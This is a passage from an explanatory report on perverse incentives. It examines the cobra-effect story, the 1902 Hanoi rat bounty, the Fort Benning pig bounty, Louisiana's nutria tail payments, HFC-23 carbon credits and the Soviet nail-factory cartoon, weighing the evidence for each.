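The Society charges that the story caricatured Indians as "cunning opportunists" and that continuing to use the name is "not innocent shorthand". It would like people to say "perverse incentive", "incentive trap", "policy backfire" or "unintended consequence" instead, or to redefine the cobra effect as misinformation that spreads because nobody checked the source.

The Society concludes that the snake rumour reflected colonial imagination. Its best evidence is the English newspaper report of 1876 about "the wily Hindoo", and prejudice clearly helped that version spread. The Society also finds it striking that nobody in the Indian records accused people of breeding tigers or wolves for rewards, though a tiger was worth up to 500 rupees in some provinces. A simpler explanation for the difference is that a villager could hide snake eggs far more easily than a tigress.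 Twain also accused Americans of raising wolves, so such accusations were not made only against Indians.

A defender of the name could reply that the story makes fun of the officials, who spend public money making their own problem worse. Modern tellers do tend to side with the breeders. Steven Levitt, the economist who co-wrote the *Freakonomics* books, said on the podcast that he hoped he would have been quick to copy a neighbour breeding rats or cobras. Heissenberger calls the breeders enterprising.

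This reply answers only part of the charge. "Wily" and "enterprising" describe the same behaviour, and the officials look foolish only if the Indians cheated them. Admiring the Indians for cheating doesn't make the accusation any better founded. Vann's "rat effect" would have a firmer basis, since the Hanoi bounty is in the archives. But it would still name the effect after a colonised people outwitting their rulers, so it might not satisfy people who object to the caricature as well as the inaccuracy.

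Another possible defence is that the name has become a mere label. An economist can call a subsidy a cobra effect without believing in the Delhi breeders, just as people can accuse someone of burying their head in the sand without believing that ostriches do it. The label also has a narrower meaning than some of the Society's replacements. "Unintended consequence" covers almost anything, including good surprises, whereas a cobra effect is supposed to be a remedy that rewards people for producing the problem. But Siebert's example of welfare benefits and Heissenberger's of scrapped cars already fall outside that meaning, which weakens this advantage.

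"Cobra effect" is hard to use as just a label because, unlike "perverse incentive", whose meaning is fairly clear from the words, it means nothing to someone who hasn't heard the story. Anyone who uses the term with a new audience has to tell them about the cobras, and most of them will remember the story as something that happened in Delhi.

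## The Hanoi rat bounty of 1902

In 1902 the city government of Hanoi, the capital of French Indochina, paid people for rats' tails because it feared plague. The historian Michael Vann, who proposed the name "rat effect", spent years reconstructing the episode from archives in France and Vietnam, and most accounts in English depend on his work.

### Sewers and plague

The French seized Hanoi in the 1880s and rebuilt much of it for themselves. Vann told Franceschini in a 2020 interview, *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that about 90% of the population lived in the Old Quarter, on a third of the city's land. People there fetched water from public fountains, and collectors took away human waste in buckets before dawn. The French villas had running water and flush toilets, and in the 1890s the French laid modern sewers beneath them. The sewers helped against cholera, but they also suited brown rats,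 which met no predators underground and could climb the waste pipes into the villas. French residents began to report rats coming out of their toilets.

Meanwhile, plague was spreading from southern China. It killed more than 80,000 people in Canton and reached Hong Kong in 1894, where the bacteriologist Alexandre Yersin identified the microbe that causes it. In 1898 another French researcher, Paul-Louis Simond, discovered that rat fleas carry it. Hong Kong recorded 1,651 cases in 1901. Steamships ran from there to Tonkin, in northern Vietnam, so officials in Hanoi had good reason to expect infected rats. Vann also mentions trains from the Chinese province of Yunnan, but that railway was not complete until 1910, so in 1902 the rats more likely came by ship.

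### Hired hunters and a public bounty

Retellings often combine two schemes. In one, the city hired Vietnamese workers to kill rats in the sewers. They worked in the dark, in human waste, catching animals that might be carrying plague. In the other, the city offered one cent to anyone who brought in a rat's tail.

On Freakonomics in 2012, Vann said the hired hunters came first. They were soon killing thousands of rats a day, he said, but this seemed to make no difference, so officials turned to the public. Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, an article based on a talk by Vann, gives the same order. It says the French "extended" the one-cent bounty to everyone in the city, which suggests that they had already been paying the hunters by the rat.

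Eight years later, Vann gave Franceschini a different order of events. In that account, the sewer workers refused the job and went on strike, the city offered the bounty, and people seemed to kill hundreds of thousands of rats only after that.

The order determines what the surviving figures mean. They are counts of dead rats if they come from the hunters, who worked before the public bounty, but counts of tails if they come from the bounty, and some of the rats that lost them may still have been alive.

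### The daily counts

The figures come from a file that Vann opened in 1995 at the French colonial archives in Aix-en-Provence. He was bored with tax and road-building records and asked for the file because its title was "destruction of animals in the city". In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), he described it as 100 to 120 printed sheets giving the number of rats killed each day in Hanoi's two districts, from about April to July 1902. The file contained little explanation of the numbers. Vann published his research in 2003 as *Of Rats, Rice, and Race*.

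He has quoted some of the counts in interviews. Others appear in popular retellings, such as Everything Everywhere Daily's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre of 1902* and Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*, which takes its peak figure from the travel website Atlas Obscura.

| Date in 1902 | Rats reported killed | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 500 | Vann, speaking to Gilbert |
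| Last week of April | 7,985 in the week | Everything Everywhere Daily |
| 19 May | 7,442 | Vann on Freakonomics |
| 30 May | 15,041 | Popular retellings |
| 12 June | 20,114 | Vann on Freakonomics |
| 21 June | 20,112 | Atlas Obscura, through Saigoneer |
| Last sheet, July | 0 | Vann, speaking to Franceschini |

The April figures are consistent. A weekly total of 7,985 averages about 1,140 a day, and Vann remembers counts of 500, 700 and 1,000 for the first three days.

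The two peaks look like a single entry that someone miscopied, since 12 and 21 are the same digits reversed and the totals differ by only two rats. Vann's version is better because he had the list in front of him when he gave the figure on the podcast, although he did say "I believe". If both entries are genuine, the peak was still 12 June.

A bigger doubt is whether anyone killed that many rats. Saigoneer says that Hanoi had nine miles of sewers. Killing 20,114 rats there in one day would mean one rat for every 72 centimetres of sewer. Counts of 7,000 to 14,000 were common on other days. The hunters could hardly have kept killing rats at this rate unless new ones were constantly moving in or many came from somewhere else. If the city was paying them by the rat, they had a reason to look elsewhere, or to exaggerate. Vann told Franceschini that the daily count "was really a best guess".

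The municipal report for Rangoon, in British-ruled Burma, recorded 345,750 rats killed in 1920–21 but barely discussed them, as the historian Saha notes in *A Historiography of Great Animal Massacres*. That is about 950 a day in a city much larger than Hanoi. On 12 June alone, Hanoi reported about as many kills as Rangoon did in three weeks.

Two reports from the time suggest that hired hunters, not the public, caught most of the rats counted. On 9 June, three days before the peak, the senior French official in Tonkin reported that French residents were complaining about rat catchers who climbed out of manholes covered in filth and carrying hundreds of bloody rats. In July, the same month the counts fell to nothing, a Dr Serez told his superiors that the catchers had gone on strike for higher pay.

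Some evidence suggests otherwise. Vann and Clarke's 2018 graphic history of the rat hunt includes a list of original documents, which names the Commissaire Central, the head of the city's police, as the author of the forms. Vann told Franceschini that people took their tails to a police station, so the police may have been counting tails. (In the version told on Freakonomics, people took them to city hall.) The figures still seem to fit the hunters better, at least until mid-June. If so, the famous figures come from a scheme that nobody has connected with rat farming, and they don't show how many tails the public bounty brought in.

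### What a tail proves

Officials accepted tails because they didn't want thousands of dead rats at city hall. At around 300 grams each, 20,000 rats would weigh six tonnes, and some might have had plague.

A tail was an imperfect proxy for a dead Hanoi rat, though, since the rat could be alive, from elsewhere, or bred for the bounty. By Vann's account, people exploited all three possibilities. Some cut off the tails and let the rats go, some brought in rats or their tails from all over Tonkin, and some bred rats on farms outside the city.

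These frauds would have had different effects. When people cut off a rat's tail and let it go, the city paid one cent and had just as many rats. The effect of smuggling depends on what people brought in. Vann told Gilbert that traffickers brought tails to Hanoi, which would have cost the city money but done little other harm. He told Franceschini that they brought the rats themselves. Live rats from elsewhere would have carried their fleas into the city, which the health officials were trying to prevent.

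Asking for whole carcasses would have stopped people from releasing the rats they had caught, but not from smuggling or farming rats, because a dead farmed rat looks the same as a dead wild one.

Farming was also slow. According to Saigoneer, a pair of rats can produce 35 to 70 young a year. At a cent a tail, a pair would have earned 35 to 70 cents a year, before the cost of food. Vann says officials discovered the fraud after about three months. By then a pair would have had roughly 9 to 18 young, few of which would have had time to raise litters. Supplying 20,000 tails in that time would have taken between 1,100 and 2,300 breeding pairs. Catching or buying rats in the countryside was faster. Although farming is better remembered, smuggling may therefore have supplied more of the false tails.

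### Who saw the rat farms

The file in Aix does not mention farms. Vann learned about them from other records, memoirs and medical reports, which he looked for in Aix, Marseilles, Paris and Hanoi over about six years.

On Freakonomics he said that a health official came across a rat farm while checking a village just outside the city limits. He told Gilbert that officials first noticed rats without tails outside Hanoi, then investigated and found farms in several villages, and later uncovered the smuggling. He didn't name the official, a village or a document in either interview, or say how many rats the farms held. The retellings are no more specific. Now I Know's *The Worst Way to Calm the Rat Population?* quotes Atlas Obscura on health inspectors who found "pop-up farming operations", but it cites no new witness.

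The witness accounts are probably among the documents that Vann and Clarke include in their book. These include Claude Bourrin's memoir of his life in Indochina between 1898 and 1908, Dr Le Roy des Barres's report on deaths in Hanoi in 1903, Dr Ortholan's history of plague in Indochina, and a study of plague by Gaide and Bodet. Bourrin and Le Roy des Barres look the most promising because their subjects are closest to the events, but the book's list of documents doesn't link the farms, the smuggling or the tailless rats to any particular one.

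By Vann's account of the Hanoi bounty, an official went to a village and saw the rats. That is still much better evidence than there is for cobra breeding, where officials passed on a rumour.

But all the known witnesses to the fraud are French. Saigoneer notes that Vietnamese accounts of the period are hard to find, and that Vann drew on nationalist poems for some idea of what people thought. Officials whose campaign was failing had a reason to blame Vietnamese cheats. The farms would have been an odd excuse to invent, though, because they made the officials look foolish, and Vann says the officials were furious at being outsmarted.

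Vann has his own reason to enjoy the episode, which he sees as a story of "the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful". But he can't have shaped his research to suit economists if, as he told Franceschini, he had never heard of perverse incentives until the Freakonomics producers rang him in 2012, nine years after his article came out.

### The five claims

| Claim | What happened in Hanoi | Standing |
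|---|---|---|
| Officials offered a reward | One cent for each tail | Contemporary records show it, according to Vann |
| People could game it | A rat can live without its tail | Follows from the terms |
| People did game it | Tailless rats, farms and smuggling | Vann reports it from records and memoirs, without saying which |
| Officials noticed and withdrew it | They noticed; the end of the bounty is less clear | Good evidence for the first half only |
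| The problem ended up worse | No count of living rats | Later statements only |

Now I Know says that the bounty ended almost as quickly as it had begun. Vann told Franceschini that the authorities came to see other measures as more effective, such as quarantining the sick, burning their belongings and often their homes, and seizing the bodies of the dead. This implies that they gave up on the bounty, but his interviews give no date or order for its cancellation.

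According to one account, a professor named Nguyễn Văn Tuấn claimed that the authorities were paying a higher reward of four cents a rat by 1904, and that the campaign killed 55 million rats in all. The 55 million figure is hard to believe, since killing that many would have taken seven and a half years at the rate of 12 June. The higher reward is at least possible. Vann himself has spoken of "a few cents" a tail, and a city that still had plague might well have tried again. If officials were offering a bounty in 1904, they had either never cancelled it or brought it back after they knew about the farms.

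Vann told Saigoneer in 2019 that the French were angry because their spending was "actually increasing the number of rats in Hanoi". Many retellings also say that the number rose, but none of them gives a count of living rats from before or after. In a more modest summary in 2003, Vann said that the hired teams had no lasting effect and that the results were unexpected.

The frauds Vann describes may or may not have increased the number of rats. Rats on a farm outside the city added to Hanoi's problem only if they got into the city. Vann says that farmers cut off rats' tails and let them go so that they would breed, but he doesn't say how many reached Hanoi. He also doesn't say that breeders released their animals when the money stopped, which is how the Delhi story ends. One would also have to weigh any increase against the number of rats people killed, possibly hundreds of thousands.

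Plague did get worse after the rat hunt, and Hanoi had 159 cases and 110 deaths in 1903. But ships were still arriving from infected ports, and an international exhibition in 1902 and 1903 brought in extra cargo, which may have carried rats. The case numbers are also unreliable, because families hid sick relatives from officials who might burn down their houses. Even accurate numbers could mislead, since plague in the region rose and fell with the seasons. In Hong Kong, cases fell from 701 in May 1901 to 27 in August, so a rat campaign that started in May could have seemed successful by the end of the summer even if it had killed no rats.

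The bounty failed to rid Hanoi of rats or keep out the plague, but there is no good evidence that it made either problem worse. If French policy did increase the number of rats in the city, the sewers are a more likely cause than the bounty.

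## Three reward schemes whose results were measured

Nobody counted the living rats in Hanoi or cobras in India, so nobody can say whether paying for dead ones increased their numbers. Better measurements exist for three recent schemes: a bounty on wild pigs at an American army base, a bounty on a marsh rodent in Louisiana, and payments to chemical plants for destroying a waste gas.

### Wild pigs at Fort Benning

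Fort Benning is an infantry training base of 737 square kilometres, mostly in Georgia. Wild pigs had lived there since the middle of the twentieth century, and they ate protected tortoises, dug up rare plants and got in the way of training. In June 2007 the base began paying hunters for pigs' tails, hoping to wipe the pigs out. Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams (2017), in *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities*, report that the base paid $25 a tail until January 2008, when it raised the price to $40 because hunters were complaining about the cost of fuel. Popular accounts give only the $40 price. The base paid $35,950 in bounties for 1,138 pigs, which means it bought 638 tails at $25 and 500 at $40.

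The researchers were already photographing pigs on the base for another project, so they could watch what happened under the bounty. Their two study areas each covered about 36 square kilometres. Hunters in the southern area could put out bait, set traps and (after a safety course) shoot at night, but the base banned all three in the northern area. Cameras at 24 to 27 sites in each area took a picture every three minutes for five to seven days at a time. Between July 2007 and February 2008 they took nearly 875,000 pictures, about 26,000 of which showed pigs.

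| | South, first survey | South, last survey | North, first survey | North, last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs per square kilometre | 1.52 | 3.52 | 1.58 | 1.95 |
| Average size of a family group | 4.0 | 13.3 | 5.6 | 13.7 |
| Young per adult female | 1.06 | 3.38 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

The number of pigs in the south more than doubled, an increase well beyond the margin of error. The 23% rise in the north could be due to chance.

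Ditchkoff and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the growth. The base gave hunters free bait, and they spread 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of canteen slops. That is more than 50 kilograms of food for every pig they killed, and well-fed sows start breeding younger and have larger litters. The researchers also think some hunters targeted big males, which make better trophies. Killing males does little to slow population growth, because the remaining males can mate with all the females.

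There is reasonable evidence that bait helped the pigs multiply, but other factors complicate it. Pigs increased faster where hunters could put out food. However, the southern area is low-lying hardwood forest, the northern one is mostly pine, and the region had an unusually heavy acorn crop in the autumn of 2007. Family groups and litters grew nearly as much in the north, where hunters put out no food, although the researchers must have left at least a tonne of corn there over the winter to bring pigs in front of the cameras. The southern population was also recovering from a low point. It had been 2.74 pigs per square kilometre in 2006, before a severe drought, but the final figure of 3.52 was higher than in any of the three years before the bounty.

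The evidence for trophy hunting is weaker. Males became scarcer in the southern photographs over the winter, but the hunters don't seem to have shot an unusual share of them. Of the 78 pigs that hunters reported killing in the south, 35 were male and 43 female, and the cameras there recorded between 0.7 and 2.2 adult males for each adult female.

The bounty may have failed mostly because it led to few extra kills in a year when the surviving pigs had plenty to eat. Before the bounty, hunters had killed an average of 939 pigs a year on the base, and the population had stayed about level. The bounty brought in 1,138. Hunters would probably have shot most of those pigs without the Army's payments.

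Ditchkoff and colleagues report no cases of people buying tails from meat processors and selling them to the Army at a profit, as the popular version claims, though they weren't looking for any. Hunters handed in about two tails for every square kilometre of the base open to pig control, while the cameras had found only roughly one and a half pigs per square kilometre at the start. Pigs breed quickly, which could explain the difference, and hunters reported kills at much the same rate in the southern study area. Cheating with bought tails would have cost the Army money but added no pigs to the base, so it can't explain the growth in their numbers.

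### Nutria in Louisiana

Nutria are large South American rodents that eat the roots of marsh plants. Once the plants are gone, tides and storms wash away the bare soil, and the marsh can turn into open water. Nutria arrived in Louisiana in the 1930s, when some escaped from fur farms and others were released.

For twenty years the fur trade gave trappers a reason to kill nutria without a bounty. They took more than a million a year from 1962 until the early 1980s, and nobody reported damage to the marshes while the market was strong. Then prices fell, and by the winter of 1999–2000 the catch was down to 20,110. An aerial survey in 1999 put the damaged area at 102,585 acres, or about 415 square kilometres. Louisiana had voted for a bounty of 25 cents in 1958 but never funded it. In November 2002 the state began paying registered trappers and hunters $4 a tail.

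The catch rose from 24,683 nutria in the last winter without payments to 308,160 in the first winter with them. Louisiana's bounty revived a trade that had almost disappeared, whereas the one at Fort Benning had barely changed what hunters did. The figures below, for selected seasons, come from the state's annual report, Manuel (2025), *Nutria Harvest and Distribution 2024-2025*. The damage figures are estimates from the survey each spring, after the hunting season.

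| Season | Payment per tail | Nutria taken | Total paid | Damaged marsh, acres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | None | 24,683 | None | 79,444 |
| 2002–03 | $4 | 308,160 | $1,232,640 | 82,080 |
| 2004–05 | $4 | 297,535 | $1,190,140 | 53,475 |
| 2006–07 | $5 | 375,683 | $1,878,415 | 34,665 |
| 2009–10 | $5 | 445,963 | $2,229,815 | 8,475 |
| 2013–14 | $5 | 388,264 | $1,941,320 | 4,181 |
| 2016–17 | $5 | 216,052 | $1,080,260 | 5,866 |
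| 2017–18 | $5 | 170,471 | $852,355 | 16,424 |
| 2018–19 | $5 | 223,155 | $1,115,775 | 14,652 |
| 2020–21 | $6 | 312,118 | $1,872,708 | 8,436 |
| 2021–22 | $6 | 203,824 | $1,222,944 | 4,682 |
| 2023–24 | $6 | 401,312 | $2,407,872 | 5,547 |
| 2024–25 | $6 | 357,015 | $2,142,090 | 3,854 |

The yearly payments add up to about $36 million over 23 seasons. Manuel's total of $42.5 million is too high, apparently because it prices every tail at the current $6.

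Damage to the marshes has fallen by about 95% since the payments began, though not necessarily all because of the bounty. The damage had already dropped by more than a fifth between 1999 and 2002, when hardly anyone was trapping, so something else was helping. There is better evidence from 2017–18, when hunters took only 170,471 nutria and the damaged area nearly tripled within a year. The state raised the payment to $6 in 2019, the catch recovered, and the damage shrank again. But the link between catch and damage is loose, since the damage kept falling in 2021–22 despite a poor catch. Manuel also warns that nutria are moving into swamps, where observers in a helicopter can't easily see what they have eaten.

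These numbers still make it hard to maintain that bounties always backfire. People can judge this scheme partly because the state doesn't rely on the tails it pays trappers for to measure success. Instead, observers fly 155 lines across the coast every spring and map the damaged marsh. Extra tails, real or false, do not improve the survey results.

### What stops people from cheating in Louisiana

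A tail doesn't prove that a nutria is dead, just as it didn't prove that a rat was dead in Hanoi, where people cut off tails and let the rats go. Louisiana addresses this problem with rules, published in the Louisiana Administrative Code's *Coastwide Nutria Control Program*, and by handling the tails carefully.

- **Who can take part.** Each hunter needs a trapping licence, a registration number and the signature of a landowner in the coastal zone. They have to describe the property, and since 2003 they have had to supply a map of it.
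- **Which tails count.** Hunters have to catch the animals on that property during the open season, which runs from 20 November to 31 March. The tails must be whole, fresh or well preserved, and more than seven inches long. This prevents hunters from cutting one tail into two, and it makes very young animals worthless.
- **What happens at the counter.** Contractors count the tails in front of the hunter, who marks on a map where the animals came from and signs for the total. State staff check some of the counts at random.
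- **What happens afterwards.** Contractors take the tails to a waste site, which weighs the vehicle on the way in and out, and an employee there watches them go into a pit. Nobody can hand in the same tail twice.

Anyone who breaks the rules commits an offence and may lose the right to take part.

These rules make it harder to bring in nutria from elsewhere, but a hunter can still do so by giving a false location. The rules also don't require a carcass, so a hunter could cut off a nutria's tail and release it alive. This is unlikely to be common, because hunters say they shoot 87% of their nutria. Farming nutria for the reward doesn't look promising either, since Louisiana's fur farmers failed partly because their nutria bred poorly.

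*Coastwide Nutria Control Program* (Manuel, 2026), a presentation to state officials by the people who run the programme, lists "difficult to manage fraud" and the need for intense oversight among the programme's drawbacks. One participant handed in 63,118 tails in 2024–25, worth about $379,000, an average of 478 a day for the whole season. Participants can have assistants, and a well-organised crew might manage that many, but an auditor would want to check the figure.

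Few of the tails also come from where the damage is worst. In 2025 the surveyors found 93% of the damaged marsh in Terrebonne Parish, which supplied less than a tenth of the tails. The biggest share came from Plaquemines Parish, where the surveyors found no damage. Hunters earn $6 for each nutria anywhere on the coast, so they go where the animals are easy to shoot.

### What one tonne of refrigerant earned

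The third reward was for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. Chemical plants produce it as waste when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22, and unless someone pays or forces them to burn it, they usually release it into the air.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, industrialised countries accepted limits on their emissions. The treaty's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let projects in developing countries earn a credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the atmosphere. Whoever bought the credit could emit one tonne more. The CDM Executive Board issued the credits, though retellings sometimes wrongly say that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research, ran the scheme.

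The sum for one tonne of refrigerant goes like this:

1. A plant that makes one tonne of refrigerant at a waste rate of 3% also makes 30 kilograms of HFC-23. Rates usually lie between 1.5% and 4%, and 3% was the most that the main version of the rules would credit.
2. The Kyoto rules counted a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Burning 30 kilograms of it therefore earned 351 credits.
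3. The plant sold the credits. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2010), a campaign group, cites a contract for about 129 million credits at €775 million, or roughly €6 each. At the market prices of 2010 they would have fetched €1.76 billion, or about €13.60 each. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016), the price had peaked above €24 in 2008.

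Most of the plants were in China, where the government took 65% of the revenue, a detail that popular accounts tend to leave out.

| Price per credit | Income from one tonne of refrigerant | Left after the Chinese tax |
|---|---|---|
| €6 | €2,106 | €737 |
| €13.60 | €4,774 | €1,671 |
| €24 | €8,424 | €2,948 |

Burning the gas cost less than €1 per credit, and much less once a plant had paid for its incinerator. The refrigerant sold in China for 8,000 to 15,000 yuan a tonne in 2008, very roughly €800 to €1,500. Even after tax, a plant with the cheapest credit contract could earn almost as much from burning the waste gas as from selling the refrigerant at its lowest price, and it could earn more if it sold its credits at market prices.

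A plant could increase this income by making more refrigerant or by producing more waste per tonne. Each extra percentage point of waste earned 117 credits per tonne of refrigerant, worth about €700 at the contract price before tax.

### The limits on credits, and how plants behaved around them

The rules limited the credits a plant could earn, although many retellings conclude from this arithmetic that factories made unlimited amounts of unwanted refrigerant. According to SourceWatch's wiki page *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction*, the treaty's members acknowledged at a 2005 meeting in Montreal that crediting new plants could raise production. From the third version of the rules onwards, a plant could earn credits only if it had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. The rules capped the refrigerant that counted each year at the plant's highest annual output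 in that period, and the waste rate at the lower of 3% and the plant's own lowest rate in that period.

One plant's project document, on the CDM Executive Board's *Project Design Document Form*, shows how the two limits worked together. The plant produced 18,106.5 tonnes of refrigerant in its best year, and its lowest waste rate was 1.64%, so it could claim for up to 296,947 kilograms of HFC-23 a year, or about 3.5 million credits. It earned no credits for refrigerant produced beyond the limit.

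The limits depended on past output, which gave plants a reason to inflate it. Officials announced the first HFC-23 scheme in 2003, but the period they used to set the limits ran until the end of 2004. Michael Wara, an environmental law researcher at Stanford, was publishing doubts about the projects by 2007, according to *Perverse incentives under the CDM: a comment*. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) credits him with evidence that plants raised their output or their waste rates during those years. A plant that did so would have collected extra credits every year afterwards.

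Plants could also cheat while staying below the limits. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request that campaigners sent to the CDM's rule-makers, gives the details, drawing on 163 monitoring reports from 17 projects. Waste rates had varied a good deal before the scheme, but under it most plants ran almost exactly at the highest rate that earned credits, or just above. Two plants used up their yearly allowance early and had to run for a while without credits. Both promptly cut their waste rates, one of them to 1.1%.

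One plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its limit for credits that year, shut down in April 2008, and started again on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year. The timing could be innocent, since plants have to close for maintenance at some point and a sensible manager would choose the weeks that earned no credits. The change in waste rates is harder to explain innocently, because it shows that the plants could produce less waste and did so only when extra waste no longer earned credits.

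Munnings and colleagues, who studied 12 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013, dispute the usual conclusion. They accept that some credits were undeserved, but point out that the limits stayed fixed while demand for the refrigerant grew. They argue that without the scheme the plants would have kept growing and releasing HFC-23, so burning all of it prevented more emissions than the credits covered. They estimate that this extra reduction nearly cancelled out the undeserved credits, so the scheme had little net effect on emissions.

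Their result depends heavily on how much waste gas these plants would have released otherwise. For two of their three scenarios, they took growth rates from forecasts for all plants in developing countries, including ones not yet built, and applied them to the existing plants. In the highest scenario, emissions nearly triple between 2002 and 2013. Plants that stopped as soon as they reached their limit don't look as though they were about to grow far beyond it. The third scenario, which allows an existing plant to grow by about a quarter, seems more realistic. They are still right that the undeserved credits can't be the whole account if the plants also burned gas that nobody paid them to burn.

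The CDM's technical panel confirmed that the method had major loopholes, and the Executive Board suspended it in 2010, as Carbon Market Watch (2011) reports. A new version followed in November 2011 and credited a waste rate of no more than 1%. The European Union went further and banned companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013. That mattered because European companies were the main buyers.

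### Russian plants without the limits

Russia earned its credits through Joint Implementation, a separate part of the Kyoto Protocol for industrialised countries, under which the host government could approve projects and issue the credits itself. Russian industry had shrunk so much after the Soviet collapse that the country was far below its emissions limit anyway. Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that Russia could therefore issue undeserved credits without having to make up the difference.

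Two Russian chemical sites, at Perm and Kirovo-Chepetsk, earned credits for burning HFC-23 and another waste gas, sulphur hexafluoride. Their two original projects used the CDM's limits for 2008 and 2009, but dropped them in June 2011 and backdated the change to the start of 2010. A third project never had limits. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss examined the monitoring data and published their results in 2015. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) sets out the main findings.

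When the limits disappeared in the second quarter of 2011, waste of both gases at the original projects jumped to record levels and stayed high. Most of the increase came from a higher waste rate rather than higher production of the useful product. At Perm, waste sulphur hexafluoride rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9% once the plant could claim credits for it. Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the sites received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66–79% of all the credits they earned while they had no limits. Credits were trading above €10 in mid-2011, a price at which the surplus would have been worth about €300 million, but prices later collapsed and the plants may have received much less.

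In some periods the projects reported burning more HFC-23 than they had made, which could not have been right. The company that checked the figures accepted them.

In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss says, "we can not prove the fraud, we can just point to the facts", and a Russian expert, Michael Yulkin, rejects the finding. The company that owned the plants did not reply while Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* was being prepared. But an innocent explanation would have to explain why both gases rose at both sites whenever more waste began to earn more credits.

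### The closest to a cobra farm

| Claim | Fort Benning | Louisiana | CDM plants | Russian plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials offered a reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People could game it | Yes, with tails from elsewhere | Yes, but the rules make it hard | Yes, within the limits | Yes, with no limits |
| People did game it | Alleged | Managers worry about it | Very likely, from plant data | Very likely, from plant data |
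| Officials noticed and withdrew it | No evidence | No, they still pay | Suspended, then tightened; EU ban | No evidence |
| The problem ended up worse | More pigs, cause uncertain | No, much less damage | Disputed | Yes, through the surplus credits |

The Russian plants come closest to the cobra story. Their managers were paid to destroy something harmful that they could produce at will, and they made more of it as soon as the limits were removed. Fort Benning also ended up with more pigs, but nobody raised pigs for the money, and the hunters who put out bait were trying to kill them.

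The plants burned the extra waste gas, whereas the breeders in the Delhi story released their cobras. The harm came instead from the credits, which allowed companies elsewhere to emit more carbon dioxide in exchange for a reduction that had not happened.

The CDM plants could have supplied the missing ending if they had stopped burning their waste gas, HFC-23, when the money ran out. Munnings and colleagues estimated that they would then release the equivalent of about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. World emissions of HFC-23 reached a record in 2019, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, but a world total doesn't show which plants were responsible. Since 2020 an international agreement, the Kigali Amendment, has required the countries that joined it to have the gas destroyed, whether or not anyone pays.

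## The Soviet nail factory and the output targets behind it

In the 1950s, probably in 1954, the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* ("Crocodile") printed a cartoon of a nail so large that a crane has to lift it. A worker asks who needs a nail like that. The manager answers that this is a trifle and the main thing is that they have fulfilled the plan for nails in one go. The single enormous nail in the modern story very probably comes from this cartoon. The tiny nails and the change of target seem to come from elsewhere.

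### The cartoon

The most exact reference for the cartoon is a post on Skeptics Stack Exchange, a website where volunteers look into popular claims. The contributor places the cartoon on page 5 of issue 5 of 1954, citing "several sources" without naming them. Other accounts date it to about 1960. None of them names the artist.

The 1954 reference is at least possible. *Krokodil* came out three times a month, and Krokodil (1953), No. 35, has 16 pages and is dated 20 December, so issue 5 of 1954 should have appeared around 20 February. The year matters because *Newsweek* published a factual version of the story in 1957. A 1954 cartoon could have inspired that version, while the artist of a 1960 cartoon may have been drawing on a story that people already told.

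The English caption on Skeptics Stack Exchange loses part of the joke. In it, the manager says it is important that "we fulfilled the plan immediately". The Russian word, *srazu*, can also mean "in one go", which makes better sense here because the factory has done all its work with one nail. The caption doesn't mention tonnes, but one nail could fulfil a plan only if the planners measured output by weight.

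The publishing house of the party newspaper *Pravda* printed *Krokodil*, an official magazine. Etty's *The ‘School for Laughter’* (2016) describes its satire as state-sanctioned and notes that readers contributed to the magazine. The idea for the nail may have come from someone who worked under such a plan, but there is no evidence that it did.

*Krokodil* regularly criticised bad managers. Klinova and Trofimov (2017), in *Constructing a «Manager» Negative Image on Pages of Magazine «Krokodil» in 1953–1964*, found 1,770 items criticising managers in 432 issues. Of these, 969 (about 55%) were complaints that a manager had harmed the economy or the state. Klinova and Trofimov conclude that the magazine concentrated on faults the leadership wanted to correct.

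Some of these items were about real people. In August 1953 *Krokodil* reported that M. S. Sorotokin, the head of a mine-building organisation, had telegraphed Moscow that he had fulfilled his plan when he hadn't. The false entry came to almost a million roubles. In May 1954 the magazine described a horse on the payroll of a flax-buying station under the name N. A. Fadkin. The station deducted income tax and the tax on childlessness from the horse's wages, and the director kept the rest.

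The horse story is a reason not to dismiss an item in *Krokodil* just because it is ridiculous. But the magazine gave the horse's name and workplace, while the nail cartoon's caption doesn't identify a manager, factory or town. The magazine could have named a particular offender if the artist had one in mind, so the cartoon looks more like a joke about a type of manager that readers would recognise.

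### A factory on the Volga

*Newsweek* told the story as fact. According to the passage quoted on Skeptics Stack Exchange, a nail factory at "Kubishev" on the Volga (Kuibyshev, now Samara) had a target for the number of nails, and its manager exceeded it by making only small ones. The Construction Trust then reported a shortage of large nails, so officials changed the target to weight, and the manager made only large ones. He had never made medium nails because he saw "no quota advantage" in them.

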